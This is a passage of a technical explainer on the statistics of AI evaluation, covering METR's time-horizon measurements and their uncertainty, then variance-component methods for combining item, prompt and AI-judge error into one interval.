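Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the time horizon as a way to express AI capability in human terms. The version that METR used from January 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. They range from questions that take a person a second to software and research projects of up to 30 hours. METR calculates a model's horizon as follows:

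1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for 2 hours and 8 hours is 4 hours. If it has no successful times, a researcher estimates the length.
2. The AI model attempts each task, usually eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%.
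4. For the interval, METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap that resamples families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time.

The human time for each task stays the same throughout step 4. For 29% of the tasks, that time relies on an expert's estimate (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

The curve in step 3 is

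$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}},$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and the slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks has four times the influence of a single unrelated task instead of 16 times.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon:

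$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With *h* at 12 hours and β at 0.6, close to METR's values for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. If β were 0.8, it would be 2.1 hours.

### Few long tasks

The table shows some of the horizons METR published in late 2025 and early 2026. The older suite had 170 tasks.

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
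|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 228 tasks | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 228 tasks | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 228 tasks | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 tasks | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 tasks | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 tasks | 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h | 5.5 |

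Every row except the last predates a March 2026 correction, when METR removed a penalty that had made the curves slightly too shallow. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is more than twice as long as the longest task, and METR's David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). To establish that a model's horizon is 12 hours instead of 60, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails, but Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. With a slope of 0.6, a horizon of 12 hours implies a 37% success rate on 30-hour tasks, and a horizon of 66 hours implies 62%. A handful of tasks can't reliably distinguish these rates. If a bootstrap draw leaves out a few of the tasks the model failed, the curve may not fall to 50% until far beyond the longest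 task.

Adding more long tasks does reduce the uncertainty. METR's first upper limit for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR dismissed as probably noise from limited data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The larger suite has 31 tasks of at least 8 hours, up from 14, and the upper limit fell to 12 hours.

But models soon became too capable for the larger suite as well. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper end of the suite's range, at roughly 16 hours (Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*), and one of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol had an upper limit of 11,400 hours.

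### How accurate are the human times?

In a March 2026 research note, METR estimated the noise in its human task times by comparing different people's times on the same task, and researchers' estimates with the times people later took. About 80% of single human times were within a factor of 3 of the true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of 4. A task that a researcher estimated at 8 hours could therefore plausibly take anywhere from 2 to 32 hours.

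If the errors are independent, averaging the times from four successful attempts reduces the error from a factor of 3 to about 1.6. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, so the times are least accurate where there are the fewest tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives this as one reason not to take Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon literally.

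Errors in the human task times bias the horizons as well as making them less certain. The longest recorded times are probably partly overestimates, so most of the longest tasks are likely to be shorter than METR recorded. The errors also flatten the curve relating AI success to task time, as noise flattened the slope between rain and carbon.

Suppose METR knows accurately that a model succeeds on 73% of 2-hour tasks. A fitted curve through that point with a slope of 0.6 gives a 50% horizon of 10.6 hours. If the true slope is 0.8, the 50% horizon is 7.0 hours. The 80% horizon moves the other way, from 1.05 to 1.23 hours, because it lies on the other side of the 2-hour point. Noisy task times flatten the fitted curve, so they make a strong model's 50% horizon too long and its 80% horizon too short.

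Errors in task times flatten the fitted curve only slightly over the whole suite, because the range of task lengths is much larger than the errors. If true lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 second to 30 hours, errors as large as those in researchers' estimates would flatten a straight-line fit by about 9%. If the tasks ranged only from 1 to 30 hours, the same errors would flatten it by more than half. Weaker models reach 50% success at task lengths in the middle of the suite, with plenty of shorter and longer tasks on either side, so the errors hardly affect their time horizons.

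In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found that AI success falls much more slowly as tasks take humans longer across ordinary labour-market tasks, with a slope of −0.27. In their simulations, errors in the durations could flatten a slope of −1.08 that much only if the median error was a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. METR's noise estimates imply a median error of a factor of about 1.7 for a single human time and 2.0 for a researcher's estimate.

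### Correcting for the noise

METR applied SIMEX, which adds extra noise to the data and extrapolates back to none. It used 200 noisier datasets at each noise level and modelled the horizon as growing exponentially with the variance of the noise. For Opus 4.6, the extrapolation lowered the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon by 9%. The correction changed the 50% horizons of models released before Opus 4.5 very little.

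For frontier models in general, METR roughly estimates that the 50% horizon should be about 30% lower, though it can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. The 80% horizon should perhaps be 20% higher, with an increase of anywhere from 0% to 50% possible. The ranges are wide because the effect of noise depends heavily on which tasks get which errors. When METR added about as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the 95% range of results for Opus 4.6 ran from no change to an increase of 150%.

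The corrected horizon also depends on the assumed size of the noise. On METR's exponential curve, the corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 would be 9.6 hours if the true noise variance were half of METR's estimate, and 4.9 hours if it were double.

As a simpler check, METR capped all task lengths at 8 hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, and METR takes this as a sign that gross overestimates of a few long tasks do not explain the results. This is somewhat reassuring, but those horizons are extrapolated from the fitted curve, since no task in the capped data is longer than 8 hours.

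### Other curves and other tasks

The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will succeed almost every time on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them, and those few failures make the fitted curve shallower everywhere. METR showed the effect by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, even though the change only improved its results, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

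METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, a single slope for all models, and a simple rolling average. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable fits, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Other models' horizons generally varied less.

The choice of tasks mattered about as much. Roughly 15% of the tasks are public and models may have trained on them, so METR repeated the analysis without those tasks. Most 50% horizons moved by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. The drop came almost entirely from removing RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop only shows how much a few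 tasks can move the result.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published | 12 h |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Noise correction | 7 h 38 min |
| Noise correction, one slope for all models | 7 h 51 min |
| Noise correction, curve from survival analysis | 6 h 49 min |
| Noise correction, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min |
| Noise correction, private tasks only, curve that allows rare failures on easy tasks | 5 h 9 min |

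Every change in the table lowers the horizon. METR says that reasonable choices generally keep the horizon inside its intervals, and each change here does so on its own. But combining three of them, as in the last row, puts the horizon just below the published lower limit of 5 hours 18 minutes.

### Why cross-validation misses errors in task length

METR cross-validated each curve to see which predicts best, leaving out one whole task family at a time because tasks within a family can be very similar. The logistic curve with one slope for all models had the lowest error on both of METR's measures, although several others came close.

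This test can rank curves but can't detect errors in the task lengths. If METR had recorded every human time at twice its true value, the fitted *h* would also double. The formula depends only on the ratio of *h* to *t*, so the predicted success rates and the cross-validated error would stay the same, even though every horizon would be twice as long as it should be.

Random errors in the task lengths raise the cross-validated error, but METR can't tell how much of it they cause. Cross-validation favors the curve that predicts best from noisy inputs, which is flatter than the true curve, as in the rainfall example. It also provides little evidence about long tasks, because only 31 of the 228 tasks are 8 hours or longer.

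Nguyen and Fithian used cross-validation to test a different assumption in METR's formula, that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve shared by 26 models. In a second version, they also gave each task its own difficulty, which depends on its human time, its family and chance. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

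Both versions had lower errors than the one-slope logistic curve on held-out families, on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference could be due to chance. Some of the new horizons for these older models lie outside METR's 95% intervals. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so this correction doesn't help much with Opus 4.6.

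Nguyen and Fithian assume throughout that METR measured the human times well. Noise in those times may explain some of the flatness between 2 and 30 minutes, though it would not explain why the relationship is steeper on either side.

They also estimated each model's ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's horizons may therefore measure relative ability well even where the hours are wrong.

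### Errors shared by all the times

An error that affects all the human times in the same way is harder to deal with, because it doesn't show up in the differences between tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. If those people are unusually fast, every task looks too short and every horizon is too low. In a January 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be even faster than the people METR timed.

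*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that if all the human task times are too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, that gives a range of about 5 to 28 hours before counting any other uncertainty. An error this large is plausible for one person, since METR's own noise estimate implies a typical difference of about a factor of 2.2. It is less plausible for a whole group of professionals, whose individual differences partly cancel, unless METR recruited in a way that favoured fast or slow people.

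Part of this uncertainty disappears if METR states exactly what it is estimating. If the horizon is measured against the time that METR's professionals took, which is a fairly definite quantity, it needs no allowance for how fast other people work. A company would still need that allowance to work out what its own engineers' time is worth.

A related problem is that METR uses only the times of successful human attempts. If one person finishes a task in 3 hours and another gives up after 6, METR records 3 hours, although the second attempt suggests that the task can take more than 6. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, so the full increase may be too large. Still, counting failures would offset part of the reduction from the SIMEX correction. If the two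 adjustments multiply, the corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6 rises to between 9.8 and 11.2 hours, not far from the published 12.

Smaller conventions matter as well. Kwa notes that the arithmetic mean of the successful times would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean.

*Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, modelled the errors in its task times from the start and carried them through to the horizons. For benchmarks without human times, it collected 733 timed attempts from 17 experts and used them as examples for Claude Opus 4.7, which then estimated how long other questions take. Modelling the errors is better than treating the times as exact, but it can't show whether the 17 experts are faster than most, and estimates from a single model may share errors across many questions.

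### Horizons and doubling times

Errors in human task times affect the estimated rate of progress much less than they affect the horizons. If every human task time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the time horizons take to double does not change. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

An error that grows with task length affects the doubling time, but only slightly when the trend covers a long period. METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the errors grew gradually until the longest tasks were recorded at twice their true length, the true span would be 12.3 doublings, and the true doubling time would be 8% longer than the estimate.

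The same error matters far more over a short period. In the published figures, the horizon grew from about 3.6 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 3.4 months. Applying METR's noise correction to Opus 4.6 but not to GPT-5 lengthens the doubling time to 5.5 months. Two models with such wide intervals can't establish either rate, but the example shows why a claim of recent acceleration depends on the human times much more than the long-run trend does. Kwa reports a similar warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that because most of the longer tasks have no human times, a systematic error in their estimated lengths could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

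ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias in the human task times that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and true progress is faster than the chart suggests.

Other choices change the doubling time by more than 10%. When METR moved from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Defining the horizon differently can change the doubling time further. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers, and finds that it doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. That measure depends directly on how often the human testers failed, and METR considers many of those failures irrelevant to a task's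 difficulty.

### Are the intervals too narrow?

Critics say that METR's intervals are too narrow because they treat the human task times as known. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) acknowledges that his own reanalysis makes the same assumption and says this could be a big deal.

The bootstrap doesn't vary the human task times, but its interval already includes most of the random effect of errors that are independent between tasks. Suppose two tasks are both listed at 8 hours, but one really takes 3 hours and the other 20. A model will tend to pass the first and fail the second, which makes its results more scattered around the curve. The bootstrap measures that scatter when it draws different tasks.

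ErnestScribbler's result fits this explanation. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. If that figure applies on a logarithmic scale, the interval for Opus 4.6 would grow from 5.3–66 hours to about 4.7–84 hours. Even this may overstate the increase, if the reanalysis added simulated errors to recorded times that already contained real ones.

The critics have a stronger case about bias and shared errors, which the bootstrap can't detect. But the current intervals are wide enough that they would usually contain the true horizon despite a moderate bias. If the published horizon for Opus 4.6 is too high by the amount of METR's noise correction, an interval of that width would still contain the true horizon about 89% of the time, assuming it is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. A shared error of a factor of 2.3 would lower this coverage to about 75%.

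METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice in the analysis. The evidence supports this for the strongest models. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.5 times the estimate, while none of METR's alternative analyses moved the estimate by more than a factor of 2.3. Kwa adds that the errors are somewhat smaller when comparing models, as in other paired comparisons. Errors in the human times also largely cancel when two models have similar horizons.

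The 80% horizons are more contested. Moss argues that METR overstates them by roughly a factor of ten, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower a model's reliability more than the easy ones raise it. But METR fits its curve to results from easy and hard tasks together, so the curve should already reflect much of that variation. METR's noise correction slightly lengthens the 80% horizons, and its alternative curves mostly lengthen them too. A tenfold overstatement is hard to reconcile with these results unless Moss means something different by 80% success.

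### Longer tasks

METR's latest suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than any in the old suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results as showing that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

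Adding longer tasks should make the upper limits depend less on extrapolation, but accurate human times are harder to get for these tasks. Timing four people on a 100-hour task takes 400 hours of skilled work, so researchers have to rely more on estimates. Bias would also make narrower intervals miss the true value more often. If new tasks made the interval for Opus 4.6 as narrow, in relative terms, as the one for GPT-5, the bias that now lowers its coverage to 89% would lower it to 76%. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relationship between human time and AI difficulty may not stay steady beyond 30 hours, since the curve could flatten again as it does between 2 and 30 minutes.

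Open-ended tasks also need someone to decide whether the work is good enough. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. That result depends on the researchers' judgment as well as on the models.

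## How can one interval include items, prompts and judges, and how much wider is it?

An evaluator can include uncertainty from items, prompts and judges in one interval by varying all three, estimating how much each contributes to the variance of the score, and adding up the contributions. For a multiple-choice test with a few hundred items, the combined interval is usually only slightly wider than an item-only interval. When a single AI judge scores the answers, the combined interval can be roughly two or three times as wide as the item-only one.

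### Splitting up the variance

Educational researchers faced the same problem with essay exams, where a pupil's mark depends partly on the question and the marker. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that classical test theory puts all the error into a single term. Generalizability theory, which Lee J. Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits the error into variance components, one for each source. Researchers estimate these components from a first set of scores. They can then predict how precise an exam would be with more questions or fewer markers, and choose a design before running the exam.

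For a model whose answers a program can score, the evaluator combines every item with every prompt variant and repeats each combination several times. With *N* items, *V* prompts and *R* runs, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{prompt}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{NVR}.$$

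This is Messing's formula for a single model, with two temperature terms combined with the first two terms. The item component reflects differences in difficulty. The prompt component reflects how a prompt's wording shifts scores on all items together, and the item-by-prompt component reflects how the wording's effect varies from item to item. The residual is the variation between runs. Adding items shrinks every term except σ²(prompt)/*V*, and adding runs shrinks only the last term.

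Suppose the four variance components are 0.16, 0.0004, 0.02 and 0.04. They add up to 0.22, which is the variance of right-or-wrong scores when a model gets about two-thirds of the items right. The prompt component is less than 0.2% of the total and corresponds to a standard deviation of 2 points between prompts. With 1,000 items, one prompt and one run, the variance of the average is 0.00016 + 0.0004 + 0.00002 + 0.00004 = 0.00062, so the full standard error is 2.5 points. Almost two-thirds of that variance comes from the prompt component, because averaging over 1,000 items doesn't reduce it. The standard error is only 1.5 points if it is calculated from the variation between items alone, which leaves out the prompt component.

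| Design | Answers needed | Item-only standard error | Full standard error | Coverage of the item-only 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one prompt | 1,000 | 1.5 points | 2.5 points | 76% |
| 10,000 items, one prompt | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 2.1 points | 35% |
| 1,000 items, one prompt, five runs | 5,000 | 1.4 points | 2.4 points | 73% |
| 1,000 items, all five prompts for each | 5,000 | 1.3 points | 1.6 points | 89% |
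| 1,000 items, one of five prompts for each | 1,000 | 1.5 points | 1.7 points | 91% |

The design in the last row needs no more model calls than the first. The evaluator splits the items at random into five groups and uses a different prompt for each, which removes most of the extra error. But each group has only 200 items and a standard error of 3.3 points, so the evaluator learns little about how much the prompts differ.

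A standard deviation of 2 points between prompts is rather high for recent models. The prompt experiments with better scoring found values closer to 1 point. At 1 point, the item-only interval would have 90% coverage with 1,000 items and 59% with 10,000.

The choice of prompts adds less uncertainty to a comparison between models when they get the same prompts, because any effect a prompt has equally on both scores cancels out in the difference. Some prompts still suit one model better than the other, and adding items doesn't reduce the uncertainty this causes.

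### How a pilot separates the components

An analyst estimates the components by comparing averages at different levels. The spread among repeated answers to the same item with the same prompt estimates the residual. The spread among the averages for different prompts, minus the spread expected by chance, estimates the prompt component.

Messing recommends a pilot of at least 30 items, three prompts and five runs, or 450 answers. With the variance components above, the expected mean square between prompts (a scaled measure of their spread) is 0.04 + 5 × 0.02 + 150 × 0.0004 = 0.20. Without a general prompt effect, it would be 0.14. Subtracting 0.14 from 0.20 and dividing by the 150 answers per prompt gives back the prompt variance of 0.0004.

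That is the average result, and a single pilot can be far off. With only three prompts, the mean square falls below 0.14 about half the time, which makes the estimated variance negative. Analysts normally replace a negative estimate with zero. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a study of AI judges on MT-Bench, does this for the variation between repeated answers from Claude and Gemini, and interprets the zeros as showing that this variation is negligible compared with the residual. That interpretation would be wrong in the prompt example, because the component estimated at zero is the one that lowers coverage to 35% on the large benchmark. Running five prompts on all 1,000 items would give a negative estimate only about 3% of the time.

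### What Messing found

Messing applied the method to MMLU, to safety ratings and to ratings of political ideology. Each application used 45 versions of the evaluation, combining five prompts, three temperatures and three models. The models took the test in the MMLU application and acted as judges in the other two. The table shows how often the 95% interval from a single version contained the average over all versions (for MMLU, over all versions with the same model).

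| Application | Item-only width, as a share of the full width | Item-only coverage | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 200 questions | 43% | 93% | 93% |
| Safety, 141 responses | 57% | 80% | 93% |
| Ideology, 150 responses rated 1 to 5 | 59% | 49% | 93% |

All 45 versions used the same items, so this test shows only how well the intervals account for changes in prompt, judge and temperature. The item-only intervals would probably have lower coverage on new items.

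In the safety test, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether responses from four newer models were safe. They rated 94% of the responses safe, and their verdicts differed mostly on the rest. Disagreement over particular responses, the item-by-judge component, made up 44% of the variance in single verdicts, compared with only 4% for the item-by-prompt component.

The shares of variance are different for the overall safe rate, which averages over 141 responses. Disagreement over particular responses falls to 17%. Differences in the judges' average strictness rise from about 1% of the variance in single verdicts to 44%, because averaging over more responses does not reduce them. The choice of responses contributes 21%, the interaction of prompts with judges 12%, and prompt wording by itself less than 0.5%. In a worked example, Messing gives the safe rate as 94.2% ± 2.8 points,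 using a formula that leaves out differences in average strictness. Including them would widen the interval to about ± 3.7 points.

On 24 of the items, the item-by-judge share was 61% for a panel of stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), compared with 24% for the original panel and 28% for three open-weight models. These shares are rough because there are so few items, but they show no sign that stronger models agree more.

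On MMLU, intervals 43% as wide as the full ones had 93% coverage. If the full intervals had been the right width, the narrower ones would have had about 60% coverage, so the full intervals were much wider than this target required. Messing explains that the scores of two of the three models hardly changed with the prompt, but the full interval applies the same prompt variance to all three.

One of the five prompts was also faulty. It didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off as a result. Messing's main analysis leaves this prompt out. Accuracy ranges only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the other four, and the prompt terms account for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Including the faulty prompt and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would raise that share to 70%. Deciding which prompts are acceptable therefore matters far more here than choosing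 a formula.

A range of 1.4 points across four prompts corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Including this variation would widen the interval by only about 4% on 200 questions. On all 14,000 MMLU questions, the standard error is 0.3 points from items alone and would be about 0.8 with prompts included. The item-only interval would then have 56% coverage.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also reports that prompts, including their interaction with the model, contributed little variance compared with other sources. It treated three families of prompts as a sample from the strategies people commonly use: a basic prompt, one asking for step-by-step reasoning, and one imitating the retrieval of reference material. Three families are too few to measure the variance from prompts precisely.

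**Ideology.** The item-only interval did worst here because the judges disagreed about how conservative the responses were, both on average and for particular responses. In a second experiment, the same judges chose between two responses. Claude Haiku picked response A 5–15% of the time, GPT-4o 22–34% and Gemini 55–71%. Their average of 34% is close to at most one judge's rate, and even the full intervals contained it only 31% of the time. The evaluator should find out why the judges differ before calculating any interval. The order of the responses was probably part of the reason, since the judges had picked the second response about 81% of the time in a pilot.

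According to Messing's summary of the safety and ideology results, the item-only standard errors are 53–70% smaller than the full ones, so the full intervals would be 2.1 to 3.3 times as wide. The table implies about 1.7 times. The larger figures probably include the uncertainty from generalizing to new judges, which the formulas behind the table leave out.

### One judge or several

Using several judges is the safest way to reduce judge error, but it costs more. For the safety test, Messing compared 360 possible designs with the simplest one, in which one judge scores each response once with one prompt.

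| Design | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer items, more judges | Same | 9% lower |
| Three prompts, three judges | 9 times | 49% lower |
| Five prompts, three judges, eight runs | 120 times | Only about 5% lower again |

A bigger budget therefore helps a lot at first, but rearranging the same budget helps only a little. On MMLU, which needs no judge, a small budget was best spent on testing more questions. Asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times that of the recommended design. Once the evaluator had used all 200 questions, adding prompts halved the remaining error, but that error was probably already less than a point because the prompts differed so little.

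Messing also had three AI judges rate 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches, using five prompts each. Intervals from a single judge and prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but coverage fell to 78% with 2,000. Averaging over judges and prompts raised agreement with the human vote from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated answers on a scale, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they chose between two answers.

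Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, examined how well judged benchmarks distinguish between systems. The study used about 350,000 judgments, with 42 combinations of model and prompt, nine judges and three runs. As with scaffolds, extra items can raise reliability (again on a scale from 0 to 1) only up to a limit. With a single judge, the limit is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2},$$

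where σ²*ₛ* is the variance between systems and σ²*ₛⱼ* is the variance from judges favouring particular systems.

On MT-Bench questions, this limit was 0.60 across all nine judges, one of which was deliberately weak, and 0.80 across the six current ones. For the other three question sets, the limits ranged from 0.71 to 0.79 with nine judges and from 0.83 to 0.93 with six. By convention, a reliability of 0.8 is acceptable, so whether one judge is enough depends on which judges the evaluator considers. Even with the six current judges, MT-Bench would need a panel of five to reach 0.8.

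Better scoring instructions can replace many judges. Anand found that, on the same MT-Bench questions, switching from a general scoring guide to the benchmark's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed from 18 to three, at no extra cost per judgment.

Having judges choose between two systems' answers worked even better, raising the reliability limit to 0.986, so a single judge was enough. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, but an evaluator can cancel this effect by presenting each pair in both orders. Messing's ideology judges disagreed more when choosing between responses, but the two studies measured different things. A judge that usually picks the second answer changes the overall rate of A and B choices, but does not favour either system if each appears equally often in both positions.

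*CyclicJudge* illustrates the same distinction. Its average scores for GPT, Gemini and Claude were 8.72, 8.75 and 8.61, while the standard deviation due to judges was about 0.6 points for each model. Changing the judge could move any of these scores by much more than the gaps between them. But if a stricter judge lowered all three scores equally, the ranking would stay the same.

Anand also calculated the smallest difference between two systems that one judge could reliably detect on a scale from 0 to 5. It was between 0.41 and 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark, whereas the median of 60 improvements in published papers was 0.28 points. This comparison may be too harsh on the papers, because the thresholds reflect how differently judges treat systems ranging from 2024 models to current ones. Judges probably treat a model and a slightly modified version of it much more alike, so one judge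 could detect smaller differences between those two.

### Reporting the best of several configurations

Because scores vary between configurations, developers can also inflate a score by trying several and publishing the best. If all the configurations are equally good, the expected gain is the standard deviation of the noise multiplied by the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws, which is 1.16 for five draws. In the example with 1,000 items, a developer who tried five prompts and reported the highest score would overstate the average by about 2.5 points.

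Messing calculated the gain for 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, the number Meta tested before launching Llama 4. The figures are in Elo points, the unit of the Arena's ratings.

| How matches are scored | Gain in the 4,676-match sample | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One AI judge, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three AI judges, five prompts | 32 | 7 |

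A 41-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of matches against an equally good model. The median model on the real leaderboard has 3,464 votes at launch. Extra votes average out differences between voters but not the preferences of a single judge, which a developer can learn to exploit.

### A simpler decomposition for comparing models

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides noise into the same two parts as Miller's formula for repeated runs: data noise, from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, from variation between runs. Wang measured both for more than 100,000 pairs of models, comparing the models in each pair on the same questions.

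In these paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, so averaging repeated runs made much smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, a model with 50% accuracy needs a lead of about 11 points to be significantly better in an unpaired comparison. Either pairing the questions or averaging many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to 2 to 4 points.

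Messing found almost no benefit from repeated runs, but was estimating overall scores rather than differences between models. Variation in question difficulty accounts for most of the uncertainty in an overall score. When two similar models answer the same questions, most of that variation cancels out of the difference between their scores, and variation between runs makes up much of the remaining uncertainty. The tasks also differed, and a model's results can vary more between runs when it writes a program than when it answers a multiple-choice question.

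Wang's results also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as that of one model's score. For 400 items and 80% accuracy, the rule gives 2 points, close to the 1.8 points from Miller's paired formula in the earlier example. The evidence comes only from tests whose questions have correct answers, and Wang did not adjust for clusters of related questions.

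This two-part decomposition has no component for the effect of a prompt template shared by all questions. Wang counts prompt formatting as a possible source of prediction noise, but drawing a new format for each question would not reveal the effect of a shared template. The decomposition is therefore enough for comparing two models in a fixed setup, but claims about performance across prompts or judges require the longer formula.

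### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator who wants a single interval for all these sources can proceed as follows:

1. State the estimand. For prompts, judges, temperature and scaffold, decide whether the choice is one of many equally acceptable options or a deliberate part of what the score describes.
2. Write several prompt variants that keep the task, the answer format, the scoring and the amount of reasoning the same. Where a judge is needed, choose several plausible ones.
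3. Run a pilot in which every item meets every prompt and judge, with some repeated runs.
4. Read some of the outputs, and count the unreadable and missing ones.
5. Estimate the variance components, with an upper limit for each.
6. Use them to predict the standard error of several affordable designs, and pick one.
7. Run the chosen design and calculate the interval from all the components.
8. Show the effects of deliberate choices in a table beside the interval.

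Step 4 can prevent serious errors. When Anand first repeated judgments, the service between the researcher and the models was saving responses, and it returned stored copies of the first answer for 99.8% of the repeats. Those copies would have made the judges appear perfectly consistent.

A pilot costs little but gives only rough estimates. For the ideology ratings, Messing compared a $16 pilot with the full $75 study. The pilot correctly identified the largest variance component. It predicted the full study's variance to within 6% when judges chose between two responses, but its prediction was about 25% too low when they rated single responses. The pilot data were part of the full study, so this was an easy test. In simulations, predictions for a leading model were off by 127–154% when they used components from a cheaper, noisier model, so an evaluator should run the pilot on the model that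 the score will describe.

With few prompts or judges, the usual multiplier of 1.96 makes the interval too narrow. If nearly all the error came from differences between prompts, the right multiplier would be 2.78 for five prompts and 4.30 for three. The ordinary bootstrap doesn't fix this, because resampling three prompts understates the variance between them by a third on average. A parametric bootstrap works better. It uses the estimated variance components to simulate many datasets, each with new prompts and judges, and repeats the whole analysis on each. The spread of the results measures the uncertainty in both the score and the variance components.

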